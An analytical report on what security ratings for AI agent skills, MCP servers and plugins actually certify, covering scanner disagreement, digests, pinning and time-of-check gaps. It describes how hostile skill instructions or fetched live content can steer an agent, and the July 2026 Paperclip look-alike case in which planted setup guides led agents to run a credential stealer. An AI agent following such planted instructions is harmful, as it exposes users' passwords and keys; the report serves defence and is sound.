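# What a security rating for an AI agent component certifies when the component can change

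## Agent components, the registries that list them and the ratings they carry

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as by opening files, running commands, querying databases or sending messages. Few users build all of this themselves. Most add components, which are reusable add-ons that the agent loads or calls. A component may be a skill (a folder of written instructions), a tool server (a running program that offers functions to the agent) or a plugin (an add-on for a specific host program, the application in which the agent runs). Public catalogues, called registries or marketplaces, list very large numbers of components, and some show a security rating beside each entry. The rating may be a score, a badge, a risk level or a simple pass.

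A rating is the result of a check on a component. The component and much of what it relies on can change after the check, but the badge stays on the page.

### Skills and MCP servers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Agent Skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) count several dozen agent products that have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which has a short header giving a name and a description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

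An agent loads a skill in three stages, which the format's developers call discovery, activation and execution on the Agent Skills site. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill. When a request seems to match a description, the model reads the whole of SKILL.md and then follows the instructions, opening further files or running scripts as it goes. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. Claude reads SKILL.md, opens a second file called forms.md because the user wants a form filled in, and can run a Python script that extracts the form's fields. Only the script's output enters the text that the model reads, so the model acts on a result without having seen the code that produced it.

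Most tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which was introduced in November 2024. Before it, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate integrations; a shared protocol lets any application that supports it work with any server that does. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) distinguishes the host (the application), the client (a connector inside the host) and the server. The client requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns a tool definition for each, containing a name, a description and an input format. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026) gives the example of a tool named get_weather, with a sentence describing what it does. The model uses these definitions as guidance, chooses when to call a tool, and receives the server's response as further text.

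An MCP server can run on the user's machine, next to the files it handles, or on the internet, as the diagram in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* shows. This matters for ratings because anyone can, at least in principle, inspect the program files of a local server. With a remote server, the user sees only the tool definitions and the answers, and the operator can replace the program behind them at any time. The definitions may change too, because under the current rules of the Model Context Protocol, the set of tools that a server offers "MAY change over time".

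### Why written instructions act with the agent's permissions

A skill has no permissions of its own and works through the agent's. The model receives the host's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of SKILL.md as a single stream of text, then acts with whatever tools the host has given it. If the agent can read the user's documents and send e-mail, a sentence in SKILL.md can lead it to do both. Bundled scripts also run with the agent's permissions, which, as the software company Red Hat notes, are often the user's own.

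Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending the query and the user's data through separate channels, so that the database would never run data as a command. Li and colleagues point out that skills have no such separation, because the author's instructions and any text the skill picks up while running are both natural language, and the model processes them alike.

They express this in set notation, where A is the set of all actions open to the agent and D is the set of actions that a skill declares through its description and optional header fields. D is a subset of A, but the specification does not require D to be complete or the host to confine the skill to D. A user who approves a skill has seen D, and perhaps the text of SKILL.md on that day, but grants permission for every action in A. The approval carries over into later sessions and attaches to the skill's identity,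 not to one version of its content, so anyone who edits the skill afterwards inherits it.

This argument is about the specification, and particular hosts can be stricter. Models also differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill's instructions and a user's request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has stricter written rules, which require hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before calling any tool. Its maintainers add, however, that the protocol itself cannot enforce this, so enforcement is left to whoever builds the host.

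### From author to agent

An author writes a component and usually keeps it in a code repository. A registry lists it, either storing a copy or pointing to the repository. An installer, often a one-line command, copies the files to the user's machine, where the agent loads them. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, a personal agent that became very popular at the start of 2026. Another registry, skills.sh, serves many agents; according to MemoryPlugin's *Agent skills, explained*, the web company Vercel runs it, and its install command specifies only an owner and a repository. Users install many MCP servers directly from source repositories, without going through a registry. For a remote server, the user may only need to add an address.

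Copies therefore exist in several places and may differ. The rating usually appears on the registry's page, while the files that the agent follows are on the user's disk. Li and colleagues describe a skill's life as a cycle because each revision goes through distribution again, while existing users keep the approval they gave to an earlier version. Removing a skill from a registry does not end the cycle either, since copies remain in other repositories and on the machines of people who had already installed it.

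### The first audits and the ratings that followed

ChatGPT Plugins, OpenAI's add-on mechanism from 2023 to 2024, had a mandatory review before publication, partly automated and partly human. Neither MCP nor the skill format came with an equivalent, and problems soon appeared.

In February 2026 several security firms published counts of malicious agent skills. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign. By 16 February the registry had passed 10,700 skills and Koi's count had reached 824. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* confirmed 76 malicious payloads across 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, as of 5 February (Snyk, 2026).

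The proportions differ widely. Koi's first count comes to about 12 per cent and its second to just under 8, while Snyk's comes to roughly one payload for every fifty skills. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17 per cent. The firms sampled different sets of skills on different days in a fast-growing registry, and they did not all count the same thing, so none of these percentages is a fixed rate for ClawHub. The counts do show that ClawHub contained at least dozens of hostile skills, and probably hundreds, while agents were installing software from it.

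Ratings followed almost at once. That same month, The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) covered the first arrangement, under which OpenClaw would have VirusTotal scan every skill published to ClawHub. OpenClaw told users in its announcement that "A clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". The registry has since begun issuing its own ratings. Its audit system, ClawScan, weighs the output of several scanners, and OpenClaw says each new version is checked and rated Clean, Suspicious or Malicious. Li and colleagues still write that the major marketplaces require no security review, but that no longer holds for ClawHub if OpenClaw's account is accurate.

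Outside firms issue ratings too. The skills.sh page for a skill called clawhub (*clawhub*, 2026) carries the label "Warn" and a medium risk level, and states that Snyk audited the skill on 18 February 2026. Research groups tend to publish rates for whole collections instead of badges for single entries. Li and colleagues cite a January 2026 study that scanned 42,447 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent of them. A vulnerability is a weakness and may be accidental, so this figure is not the share of skills that are malicious. These checks can also miss malicious skills. Unit 42 found five that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026.

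### What a rating can be about, and what can change

A verdict such as "safe" can refer to three different layers.

The file layer consists of the package's instructions, scripts, header and declared permissions. ClawHub's audits mainly examine this layer. According to OpenClaw's documentation, ClawScan reviews the instructions, metadata, declared permissions and files in each release, among other things.

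The host layer is what the program around the agent permits, such as which folders the agent may open and whether it can reach the network. Li and colleagues give the example of the same SKILL.md running inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment) on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code now offers isolation modes, but the user has to turn them on. Claude Code also applies an optional header field, allowed-tools, which names the tools a skill may use, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it. Someone reading the package cannot tell which of these situations a given user is in.

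The run layer is what a particular model does with the component when given a particular request. A test run can expose behaviour that nobody spotted in the files, but it is evidence about that model, that request and those settings. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models responded differently to identical attacks carried by skills.

A verdict about one layer does not transfer to another, and each layer can shift after the check. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, define a skill as a tuple S = (M, W, P, T, V): its metadata, its workflow, the permissions it requires, the tools it calls, and its version and provenance. Later updates can alter any of these, they argue, while the skill keeps the trust that earlier versions earned. Their tuple has no entry for the model or the host, and for a rating those count as well. Five things can change:

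- The package's files: the author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, publishes new instructions or scripts.
- Its dependencies: a script relies on an outside software library, and the library's maintainer releases a new version.
- Live content: the component fetches or receives text or code at run time that is not in the rated package.
- The server's hidden code: the operator of a remote MCP server replaces the program behind an unchanged tool definition.
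- The model or settings of the agent: the user switches to another model or grants wider permissions.

Live content, which a component fetches when it runs, is the least familiar of these. One skill in Unit 42's study gave advice on financial products and fetched its product list from a website each time it ran. After installation, the publisher could edit that list to change what the agent recommended, without changing the skill's own files. Snyk warns about the same property in the clawhub skill, which has an ordinary purpose. It fetches other skills from an open registry at run time, and the agent then loads them.

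### Digests and pinning

A digest can show whether any of the package's files have changed. It is a short value that a program computes from a file's exact bytes, and it changes when any byte changes. Under SHA-256, the most common method, a file that contains only the word "hello" has a digest that begins 2cf24dba, while one that contains only "Hello" has a digest that begins 185f8db3. ClawHub computes a SHA-256 digest over a skill's whole bundle. It first packs the files with consistent compression and timestamps, so that the same content yields the same digest.

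Pinning means fixing an installation to one exact version or digest so that it doesn't follow later updates. An installer that pins the file above to the digest beginning 2cf24dba will accept "hello" and reject "Hello". Without a pin, the installer takes whatever the author last published under that name. A pin fixes only the bytes that the digest covers, which excludes live content, the code on a remote server and the user's choice of model.

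ClawHub carries two different verdicts on one listing, a skill that collects security reports on other skills. ClawHub (2026) rates version 0.2.4 "benign" with high confidence. That verdict is dated 3 March 2026 and names the language model that did the review. A later audit of the same listing on ClawHub describes the skill's purpose as largely legitimate but warns that it under-discloses behaviour that can alter security findings and read local credentials. Both verdicts may be correct if the author changed the files in between. Or the files may have stayed the same, and the later audit, which included a scanner from NVIDIA, caught something the earlier one missed. A user with a copy of the skill on disk cannot choose between the verdicts without knowing which version each one covers and when the check took place, and the same is true of any component's rating.

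## What a score or a pass was computed from

A reader can often work out what a label on a registry page was computed from. ClawHub's *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026) reports that on 4 March 2026 a language model called gpt-5-mini rated version 1.1.1 of the skill of that name suspicious, with high confidence. According to the summary, the skill's documentation describes VirusTotal checks and requires an API key (a password for an online service), but the bundled script only searches local files for fixed patterns and excludes itself from the search. "Suspicious" here therefore means that a model read the description and the code and found that they did not match, though a user who saw only the label might well have thought that an antivirus engine had found a virus. On another listing, ClawHub states that its ClawScan audit "does not execute the skill or run runtime probes".

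### How ClawHub reaches a verdict

In February 2026, ClawHub's verdict on a skill was in effect VirusTotal's. As OpenClaw described it at the time, the registry looked up the hash of the skill's bundle in VirusTotal's database and used any verdict already there. If there was none, it uploaded the bundle for analysis by Code Insight, a VirusTotal tool built on Google's Gemini model, which summarised what the code did. In both cases, approval depended on one language model's analysis of the files. A "benign" verdict approved the skill automatically, a "suspicious" one added a warning, and a "malicious" one blocked the download.

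OpenClaw has since rebuilt the process more than once. According to its announcement of a collaboration with the chip maker NVIDIA, by June ClawScan used three scanners, and an agent running on OpenAI's Codex judged each new version before publication. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), written by OpenClaw and NVIDIA employees about their employers' own tools, describes what each scanner inspects. Static rules search the files for fixed patterns, such as code that reads stored passwords. VirusTotal collects the results of about seventy antivirus engines and reputation data on web addresses. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines fixed checks with a language model to assess the skill's instructions and declared capabilities. A SkillSpector finding often means only that a skill could do a lot of damage if something went wrong, and it doesn't block the skill.

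The model that issues the verdicts also changes. In the snapshot that Koc and colleagues took on 31 May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had issued 99.6 per cent of the verdicts, and older, smaller models had issued the rest. The same verdict on two listings could therefore come from different models.

OpenClaw's current documentation lists three parts to an audit: Tencent's A.I.G scanner, SkillSpector, and a "risk analysis" by ClawScan. In September 2026 the same page also listed VirusTotal and described the static rules as internal context for the verdict. Neither now appears among the listed inputs, although a technical passage further down still names the static scanner. The page gives no reason for the change. Since July, outsiders have been able to run what OpenClaw calls its production configuration on their own machines. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) describes that configuration as SkillSpector and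 static rules with a GPT-5.5 judge, which doesn't quite match either version of the audit page. Tracing a ClawHub rating therefore requires knowing which pipeline was in use on the day of the check.

The three entries on the current audit page are also less independent than they look, because ClawScan reads the findings of SkillSpector and A.I.G before it produces its own result. If ClawScan repeats a concern from SkillSpector, the user sees one observation twice. Koc and colleagues acknowledge a related worry, that one language model's verdict may share the biases of another language model's scan.

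ClawHub now gives each release an audit status and a risk level, which OpenClaw defines separately. The audit status indicates how the user should react. Pass means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk, Review means that the user should read the findings first, Warn means that there is a high-impact concern, and Malicious means that the user should not install the release. Pending and Error mean that there is no result yet. The risk level describes how much power the component has when used as intended. A skill that publishes articles may be labeled Review and Medium because it acts through the user's account, even with nothing wrong in its files. Pass covers only visible issues, and ClawHub hides low-confidence findings from the public summary, so the definition, read literally, allows a release to pass with findings that the user never sees.

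A more basic problem is that an audit may describe the wrong component. ClawHub's *Safegraph* states in its overview that the submitted files look like the full source code of the ClawHub application. ClawHub's *Failure Analysis Report* likewise describes "ClawHub development, CLI, and moderation tooling", which is an odd match for the skill's name. Both authors may have uploaded a copy of ClawHub's code by mistake, or the judge may have read files from its own working environment. The two pages don't show which happened. In either case, the risk labels describe ClawHub's software, so they don't help a user who wants to know about a failure-analysis skill.

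### Three auditors on skills.sh

Outside firms rate the skills in the skills.sh registry. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* names three: Gen, which owns the Norton antivirus brand; Socket, which checks open-source packages; and Snyk. Their results appear on each skill's page, and since version 1.4.0 the install command has also shown them before installing. The registry hides skills that an audit flags as malicious from its leaderboard and search results, but anyone with the URL can still open the skill's page, where a warning appears before installation. The skills.sh audit page lists the same three firms, but according to SkillSafe, a vendor in the same market, the registry's API can also return results from Runlayer and ZeroLeaks.

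No judge combines the three results, so the user gets three verdicts, expressed in different terms and based on different rules. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *detecting-security-vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a skill Pass and the risk level Safe despite several findings, including that the skill downloads and runs outside packages. Gen had lowered that finding to Low because running such packages is the skill's main purpose. Snyk's *dogfooding* (2026) gives a different skill Warn and Medium for much the same behavior, fetching and running an outside program that the skill relies on. The two skills are not identical, and the firms may have had good reasons to treat them differently. Still, Gen's "Safe" evidently includes an allowance for purpose and does not mean that the skill downloads nothing.

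### Adding up a score

Some ratings are additive scores. Whoever designs one awards points for several properties, multiplies each result by a weight and adds them together. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, built such a score to decide how seriously to take scanner alarms about skills hosted on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The larger part is a codebase score, for which a language model judged how well a skill fits the project around it. The smaller part is a metadata score, which reflects the project's age, activity, size and popularity. The formula is:

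context score = 0.7 × codebase score + 0.3 × metadata score

The sampled skills averaged 65.1 on the codebase part and 42.9 on the metadata part. Weighted, these contribute 45.6 and 12.9 points, for a total of about 58.5. A total of 60 or more counts as high, and one below 40 counts as low.

The total doesn't show how much each part contributed. If both parts run from 0 to 100, a new project with no followers and a metadata score of 0 needs a codebase score of 86 to reach the high band, while an old, popular project with a metadata score of 100 needs only 43. A high metadata score can therefore make up for half of the required fit between skill and code. Yet Holzbauer and colleagues found that metadata looked much the same in repositories containing flagged skills as in 1,500 random ones, so it carried little information here.

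The score's weights were not calibrated against known malicious skills, because no public collection of them was available. The score is meant as an aid to sorting cases, and further criteria were used to pick out the fifteen skills that still looked suspicious at the end. Those fifteen averaged 51.5 on codebase and 41.1 on metadata, which gives a weighted score of 48.4, in the middle band. Someone who accepted every skill scoring 40 or more would have let in at least some of them.

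Other evidence also suggests that popularity is a poor input to a security score. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested whether seven simple features of ClawHub listings, including downloads, stars and number of versions, predicted which listings would still be visible a few weeks later. None predicted this consistently across different dates and groups of listings, and the effect of downloads reversed direction. This is indirect evidence about security, because a listing can remain visible without being safe. But a score with fixed weights is reliable only if its inputs keep the same relationship to what it measures, and the relationships tested here were not stable for even a few months.

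### Why the numbers are not probabilities

If a scanner's probabilities are calibrated, about ninety of every hundred skills it gives a 0.9 chance of being harmful will be harmful. Checking this requires defining "harmful", establishing which skills in a large sample meet that definition, and comparing the results with the scanner's probabilities. The ratings described here come with no such comparison.

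The number in a Snyk finding seems to express the scanner's confidence in that finding rather than the probability of harm. In Snyk's *product-changelog* (2026), the overall result is Fail and Critical. The page lists one Critical finding, about a suspicious download address in the instructions, and one Medium finding, about an outside dependency that could control the agent. Both carry the text "high risk: 0.90". If 0.90 were the probability of harm, the two findings would be unlikely to differ so much in severity, unless severity reflected the size of the harm. Severity seems to follow the type of finding, which has its own code. Snyk's page on the dogfooding skill shows 0.80 beside another Medium finding of the outside-dependency type.

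Scales may even run in opposite directions. A figure of 0.90 on Snyk's page is bad, whereas 90 on Holzbauer and colleagues' context score would be excellent, so averaging the two as percentages would be meaningless.

Scanners can disagree about a skill known to be malicious. The security company Trail of Bits published a malicious test skill called csv-summarizer. It is presented as a tool for summarising a table of data, but it also prints the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. ClawScan's documentation shows sample results for this skill from two scanners. Cisco's scanner returned "SAFE" with no findings. SkillSpector returned a score of 31, a severity of Medium and the recommendation "CAUTION". One of its two findings pointed to the script and was rated High.

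The skill does leak secrets, and one scanner found a problem in the script while the other didn't, so averaging Safe and Medium into "fairly safe" would be a mistake. The skill's makers built it to be malicious, so 31 doesn't mean a 31 per cent chance that it is. The scanners' names don't fully identify the measurement, because both tools can run with or without a language model, depending on settings that the sample output doesn't show.

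### How often scanners agree

The scanners also disagree across whole registries, which is stronger evidence than one odd test case. Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills, counting a result as positive if the scanner labelled the skill suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector was positive on 48.7 per cent of the skills, VirusTotal on 7.7 per cent and static rules on 6.6 per cent. All three were positive on only 468 skills (0.69 per cent). Of the skills with at least one positive result, 81.9 per cent had exactly one.

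The pattern depended on the type of risk. Of the 206 skills that the judge called malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 it called suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged about three quarters. Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners inspect different things and that none is just a worse version of another. This is plausible, but low overlap alone can't establish it, because three scanners that made many unrelated mistakes would also rarely agree. The judge's labels can't confirm it either, because the judge had seen the scanners' output, and Koc and colleagues say that the labels are not ground truth.

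Holzbauer and colleagues found similar disagreement on two registries. They collected 238,180 distinct skills from three registries and GitHub, along with the scanner results published as of March 2026. They also ran Cisco's scanner and an analysis based on GPT-5.3.

| Scanner | Share flagged on ClawHub | Share flagged on skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | – |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | – |
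| Gen Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.8% |
| Snyk | – | 7.7% |
| Socket | – | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3-based analysis | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco's scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |

The last two rows are the most useful because each shows one tool's results on both collections. Both tools flagged modestly more skills on ClawHub, so the collections probably differ. The registries' own scanners produced a much larger gap, flagging roughly 36 to 42 per cent of skills on one registry and 4 to 14 per cent on the other, so much of that gap must come from the scanners. Of the 27,111 skills.sh skills that all five tools examined, at least one tool flagged 8,402 and all five flagged 33.

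The share flagged also depends on the rule for combining results. If an alarm from any of the three auditors flags a skill, 19.3 per cent of skills.sh skills are flagged. If one flagged skill flags its whole repository, 45.9 per cent of repositories are flagged, as are 61.4 per cent of those with more than 1,000 installs. Repositories with many skills have more chances to trigger an alarm.

Knowing which scanner produced a result isn't enough to compare results over time either. VirusTotal flagged 36.2 per cent of the ClawHub skills it had scanned in the March data, but only 7.7 per cent in the snapshot that Koc and colleagues took at the end of May. The registry had grown about fourfold in between, and it may have removed some of the worst skills. The drop may also reflect a difference in what was counted, since the earlier figure includes opinions from Code Insight, while Koc and colleagues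 describe VirusTotal mainly as a collection of antivirus engines. Neither paper explains the drop, but whatever the cause, a VirusTotal flag can't have meant the same thing for a typical skill in both months.

### What a clean verdict is worth

Scanners can agree and still be wrong, so measuring their accuracy requires people to examine the skills and judge them. Xiong and Zhang of Monash University did this for a small group of ClawHub skills as part of a larger study. The registry had 65,175 listings when they copied it in June 2026, almost double its size in March. User feedback had not kept up with this growth, and 77.9 per cent of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

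Three scanners (a language-model scanner, static rules and VirusTotal) all gave a usable result for 61,990 listings. On 23,702 of these, or 38 per cent, at least one scanner raised a flag while another did not. The language-model scanner alone flagged 15,874 listings. Few of the flags were for malice. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 listings suspicious and only one malicious.

For the human check, Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose files they could reproduce exactly, so they kept only listings whose latest version matched a 20 March archive of ClawHub byte for byte in every file. Of the 276 skills that remained, at least one scanner had flagged 122, and none had flagged the other 154. They drew 180 cases, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, and weighted each so that the results would represent all 276.

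Two reviewers, with seven and five years of experience, judged every case separately without seeing the scanners' results. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on 69 flags. Here, a flag means that a skill raises a definite concern that warrants human review, for example about privacy or money. It doesn't mean that the skill is malicious, and access to sensitive functions alone doesn't justify a flag.

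Three rates measure how well the scanners matched these judgements. Sensitivity, the share of the skills needing review that a scanner flagged, was 61.06 per cent for the language-model scanner, 25.11 per cent for VirusTotal and 21.67 per cent for static rules. Specificity, the share of the remaining skills that a scanner did not flag, was highest for static rules at 95.38 per cent, followed by VirusTotal at 84.54 per cent and the language-model scanner at 81.28 per cent. Precision, the share of a scanner's flags that the reviewers agreed with, was 67.40 per cent for the language-model scanner, so about a third of its flags were on skills that the reviewers would have let through.

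Users mostly want to know how likely a skill is to need review when the scanner shows a clean result. Xiong and Zhang report this only for skills that none of the three scanners had flagged, of which 24.16 per cent needed review. For single scanners, the likelihood can be calculated from the published rates, and the figures in the rest of this calculation are this report's own arithmetic.

The starting point is the share of the whole pool that needed review, written here as r. With sensitivity S, specificity C and precision P, the definition of precision gives:

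P = S × r / (S × r + (1 − C) × (1 − r))

Solving for r, the share of skills that needed review, with the language-model scanner's rates gives 38.8 per cent. The rates for static rules and for VirusTotal give the same value, as expected, since all three describe the same pool of skills. About 107 of the 276 skills therefore needed review and 169 did not.

The language-model scanner missed about 42 of the 107 skills it should have flagged (38.94 per cent) and correctly passed about 137 of the other 169 (81.28 per cent). So of its roughly 179 clean results, about 23 per cent were wrong. The same calculation works for the other two scanners.

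| Clean result from | Skills with that result | Of these, needing review | Share needing review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scan (whole pool) | 276 | 107 | 38.8% |
| Language-model scanner | 179 | 42 | 23.3% |
| Static rules | 245 | 84 | 34.2% |
| VirusTotal | 223 | 80 | 36.0% |
| All three scanners | 154 | 37 | 24.2% |

A clean result from the language-model scanner lowered the chance that a skill needed review from about 39 to about 23 per cent. A clean result from static rules lowered it only to about 34 per cent, and one from VirusTotal to 36. Static rules have high specificity, meaning they rarely raise false alarms, but they raise so few alarms of any kind that a clean result is little evidence that a skill doesn't need review.

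These values are rough. Moving the language-model scanner's sensitivity and specificity to the ends of their published 95 per cent intervals changes its figure from 23 per cent to between 18 and 28 per cent, so the small difference between one clean result and three is meaningless.

The percentages also do not apply to ClawHub as a whole, because the 276 skills are an unusual group. Each was in the March archive and had not changed by June, whereas most of the June listings were new since the beginning of March. The matching test was also very strict. Some 31,000 of the June listings dated from before the March cutoff, and fewer than one in a hundred of those entered the pool. Nobody knows whether the rest of the listings need review as often, so multiplying the 37,842 that no scanner flagged by 24.16 per cent, which gives about 9,100, is not a reliable estimate of overlooked problems.

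These results depend heavily on the share of skills that need review. If that share were only 10 per cent and the language-model scanner performed exactly as before, 5 per cent of the skills it passed would still need review, instead of 23 per cent. Its warnings would be less reliable, though, with only about 27 per cent justified. The scanner's error rates might also differ on newer skills. Other reviewers might apply a stricter or looser standard for "needs review", which would change every figure in the table.

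*Context Matters*, by contrast, seems to show that scanners raise far too many alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 of the skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had rated as serious risks, this time together with the surrounding GitHub projects. Only fifteen, or 0.52 per cent, still looked suspicious. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Holzbauer and colleagues looked for signs of malice, so a badly written skill in a legitimate project would have passed. They also rechecked only flagged skills, so their figure doesn't measure how many bad ones the scanners missed.

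The 0.52 per cent is uncertain. The language model that did the rechecking received at most 200 lines of the SKILL.md and README files and 100 lines from each of up to three other files. Two people then inspected 18 repositories and found all of them harmless, but 18 is a very small sample for an event that may occur once in two hundred cases. Holzbauer and colleagues add that an attacker could make a project look respectable.

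The registry's operators don't claim that their scans guarantee safety. When it introduced VirusTotal scanning, OpenClaw wrote, "Security is defense in depth. This is one layer", and promised more layers and daily re-scans. Its current documentation describes the audits as strong safety signals but not a guarantee. The Unit 42 cases showed that harmful components have still passed these checks. Xiong and Zhang's figures support the operators' modest claim, since a clean result from each scanner lowered the risk at least a little. The figures give less support to the hope that combining scanners lowers it further, because a skill in their pool that had passed all three needed review about as often as one that had passed the language-model scanner alone.

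## Matching the rating to the version that will be installed

Even a correct verdict covers only the files that the auditor examined. Before relying on it, a user has to find out whether the installer will deliver those same files. This takes four steps:

1. Find the most exact identifier on the rating (a digest if there is one, otherwise a commit or a version number) and the date of the check.
2. Find the same identifier for the files that the installer would fetch now.
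3. Compare the two. If they differ, the rating describes other files, and the user needs either a new check or the older files.
4. Settle how updates will reach the installation, because the next update can end the match.

The second step, matching the rating to the version that will be installed, is often the hardest. The skills.sh install command specifies no version, so the user doesn't know in advance which version of the files they will get. Exact matches can also be scarce. Xiong and Zhang required an exact match for each listing, which left them with only 276.

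### What each identifier fixes

A listing name, such as acme/report-formatter, identifies an entry in a catalogue. Whoever controls the account can replace the entry's files without changing the name.

An author chooses a component's version number, and whether that number always refers to the same code depends on where the component is published. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, doesn't allow an author to reuse a version number, so version 1.4.2 of an npm package always refers to the same upload. A source repository has no such rule, so the author can edit a file and leave "1.4.2" in the header.

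A commit is more exact. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, stores each saved state of a repository as a commit. Each commit has an identifier, usually 40 characters long, computed from the files and their history, so the identifier fixes the contents of every file in the repository. An install command may accept a branch or tag in the same place, but these are names that point to a commit, and the repository's owner can move them to a different one. According to *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a plugin's catalogue entry may have a "ref", which is a branch or tag, and a "sha", which is a full commit identifier. If an entry has both, Claude Code fetches the commit identified by the "sha".

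A digest of all files depends only on the package's contents. If the author edits an unrelated file elsewhere in the repository, the commit changes but the skill's digest doesn't. A digest can also be used to check a copy from any source, such as a mirror or a colleague's disk.

Two digests are comparable only if both tools computed them the same way, and current tools use different methods. ClawHub hashes a packed bundle. Vercel's installer tracks globally installed skills by Git's hash of the skill's folder, according to its documentation on the hosting site Mintlify. For skills installed in a single project, it records a value called computedHash, which agentskills-cli, a compatible tool, describes as a SHA-256 digest of the installed folder's file paths and bytes. One unchanged skill would therefore have three different values, and a user who compared ClawHub's with either of the others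 would see a mismatch even though the skill was the same. An auditor who publishes a digest should also publish the method for computing it.

### A one-line change to report-formatter

Suppose a skill called report-formatter, invented for this example, lays out monthly reports. On 1 March an auditor examines version 1.4.2 and rates it Pass. On 9 March the author changes one line in a reference document inside the skill's folder but doesn't change the version number. On 12 March a user sees the Pass rating and installs the skill.

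| Identifier | At the check, 1 March | At installation, 12 March | What a comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing name | acme/report-formatter | acme/report-formatter | Nothing |
| Version number | 1.4.2 | 1.4.2 | Nothing, because the author kept the number |
| Repository commit | begins 7be1 | begins c04d | Something in the repository changed, perhaps outside the skill |
| Digest of all files | begins 5f2a | begins e913 | At least one file in the skill changed |

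The version number would have been enough to show the change if the author had called the new state 1.4.3. If the rating had included a digest of only SKILL.md, comparing digests would have shown no difference, because the edit was in another file.

No identifier in the table shows whether the new line is harmful. It might correct a spelling mistake or tell the agent to send each report to a stranger. The user has to read the change to find out, and a commit is more useful for this than a digest because Git can display the exact lines that differ between the two commits. Different digests show that the files differ, but the old files can't be recovered from a digest.

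### Stored bundles and changing repositories

What happens on 9 March depends on how the registry stores the skill. If it stores a bundle for each release, the author's edit reaches users only as a new upload. That upload has its own digest and, if the registry checks every release, its own verdict. The auditor can check the same stored bundle that the user installs. ClawHub's ratings follow this model.

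If the listing points to a repository instead, the edit is live as soon as the author saves it to the branch that the installer reads, even if the listing doesn't change. A user who installs on 12 March gets that day's files, while the listing still shows the rating given to the files of 1 March.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a catalogue entry can pin a Claude Code plugin to a commit, and an entry for a zip archive can include a SHA-256 digest, in which case Claude Code refuses to install a file that doesn't match. Both fields are optional. Red Hat (2026) describes Claude Code plugins as having "no version pinning, no content hash", so that a user who reruns the install command gets whatever is on the default branch at that moment. This is accurate only for a Git-hosted plugin whose publisher has set neither a commit nor a branch or tag, and a user can't tell whether it applies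 without reading the catalogue entry.

### What a matching digest leaves out

A matching digest on 12 March would show that the user had the rated files, but the skill could still behave differently from the one the auditor examined.

The digest doesn't cover live content, the code on a remote server, the host's settings or dependencies. Dependencies can be whole components as well as software libraries, since a Claude Code plugin can depend on other plugins. Anthropic's *Constrain plugin dependency versions* explains that such a dependency follows the latest version by default, so a new release can change it "without warning". A plugin's author can prevent this by declaring a range of acceptable versions for its dependencies. When a user installs a plugin, Claude Code also fetches its dependencies, so one approval can bring in several packages, each with its own author and release dates.

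A careful rating would include a digest of the package, a list of its dependencies with their exact versions, and the name and settings of the host the auditor assumed.

### Time of check and time of use

Programmers have long called this problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. In the textbook case, a program checks that a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, an attacker replaces the file with a link to another one that the user may not write to. The check was correct, but the program opens a different file from the one it checked. The usual remedy is to open the file first, then check and use that open file instead of looking it up by name again.

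With registries, the gap between check and installation lasts for days. The user in the example installs report-formatter eleven days after the check and three days after the skill changed. The user is still exposed after installation, because the agent rereads the skill's instructions whenever a task calls for them, and an automatic update may have replaced them. The equivalent of the programmer's remedy is to install by digest or commit rather than by name, because the files behind a name can change.

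### The Paperclip look-alikes of July 2026

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a case on skills.sh in which an attacker used this gap. On 2 July 2026 the attacker used a new GitHub account to copy all the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its useful skills, into an organisation with a nearly identical name. By 5 July skills.sh showed installs for the copied skills, including 2,264 for one of them, and their files were still identical to the originals.

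On 6 July the attacker added malicious code to the server program in the same repository. The skills' documents stayed clean until 11 July, when the attacker put a setup guide in seven places, including the folders of several skills. Agents that followed the guide would download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. That day the skills ranked eighth on the registry's 24-hour trending list, which showed 46,600 installs across six of them.

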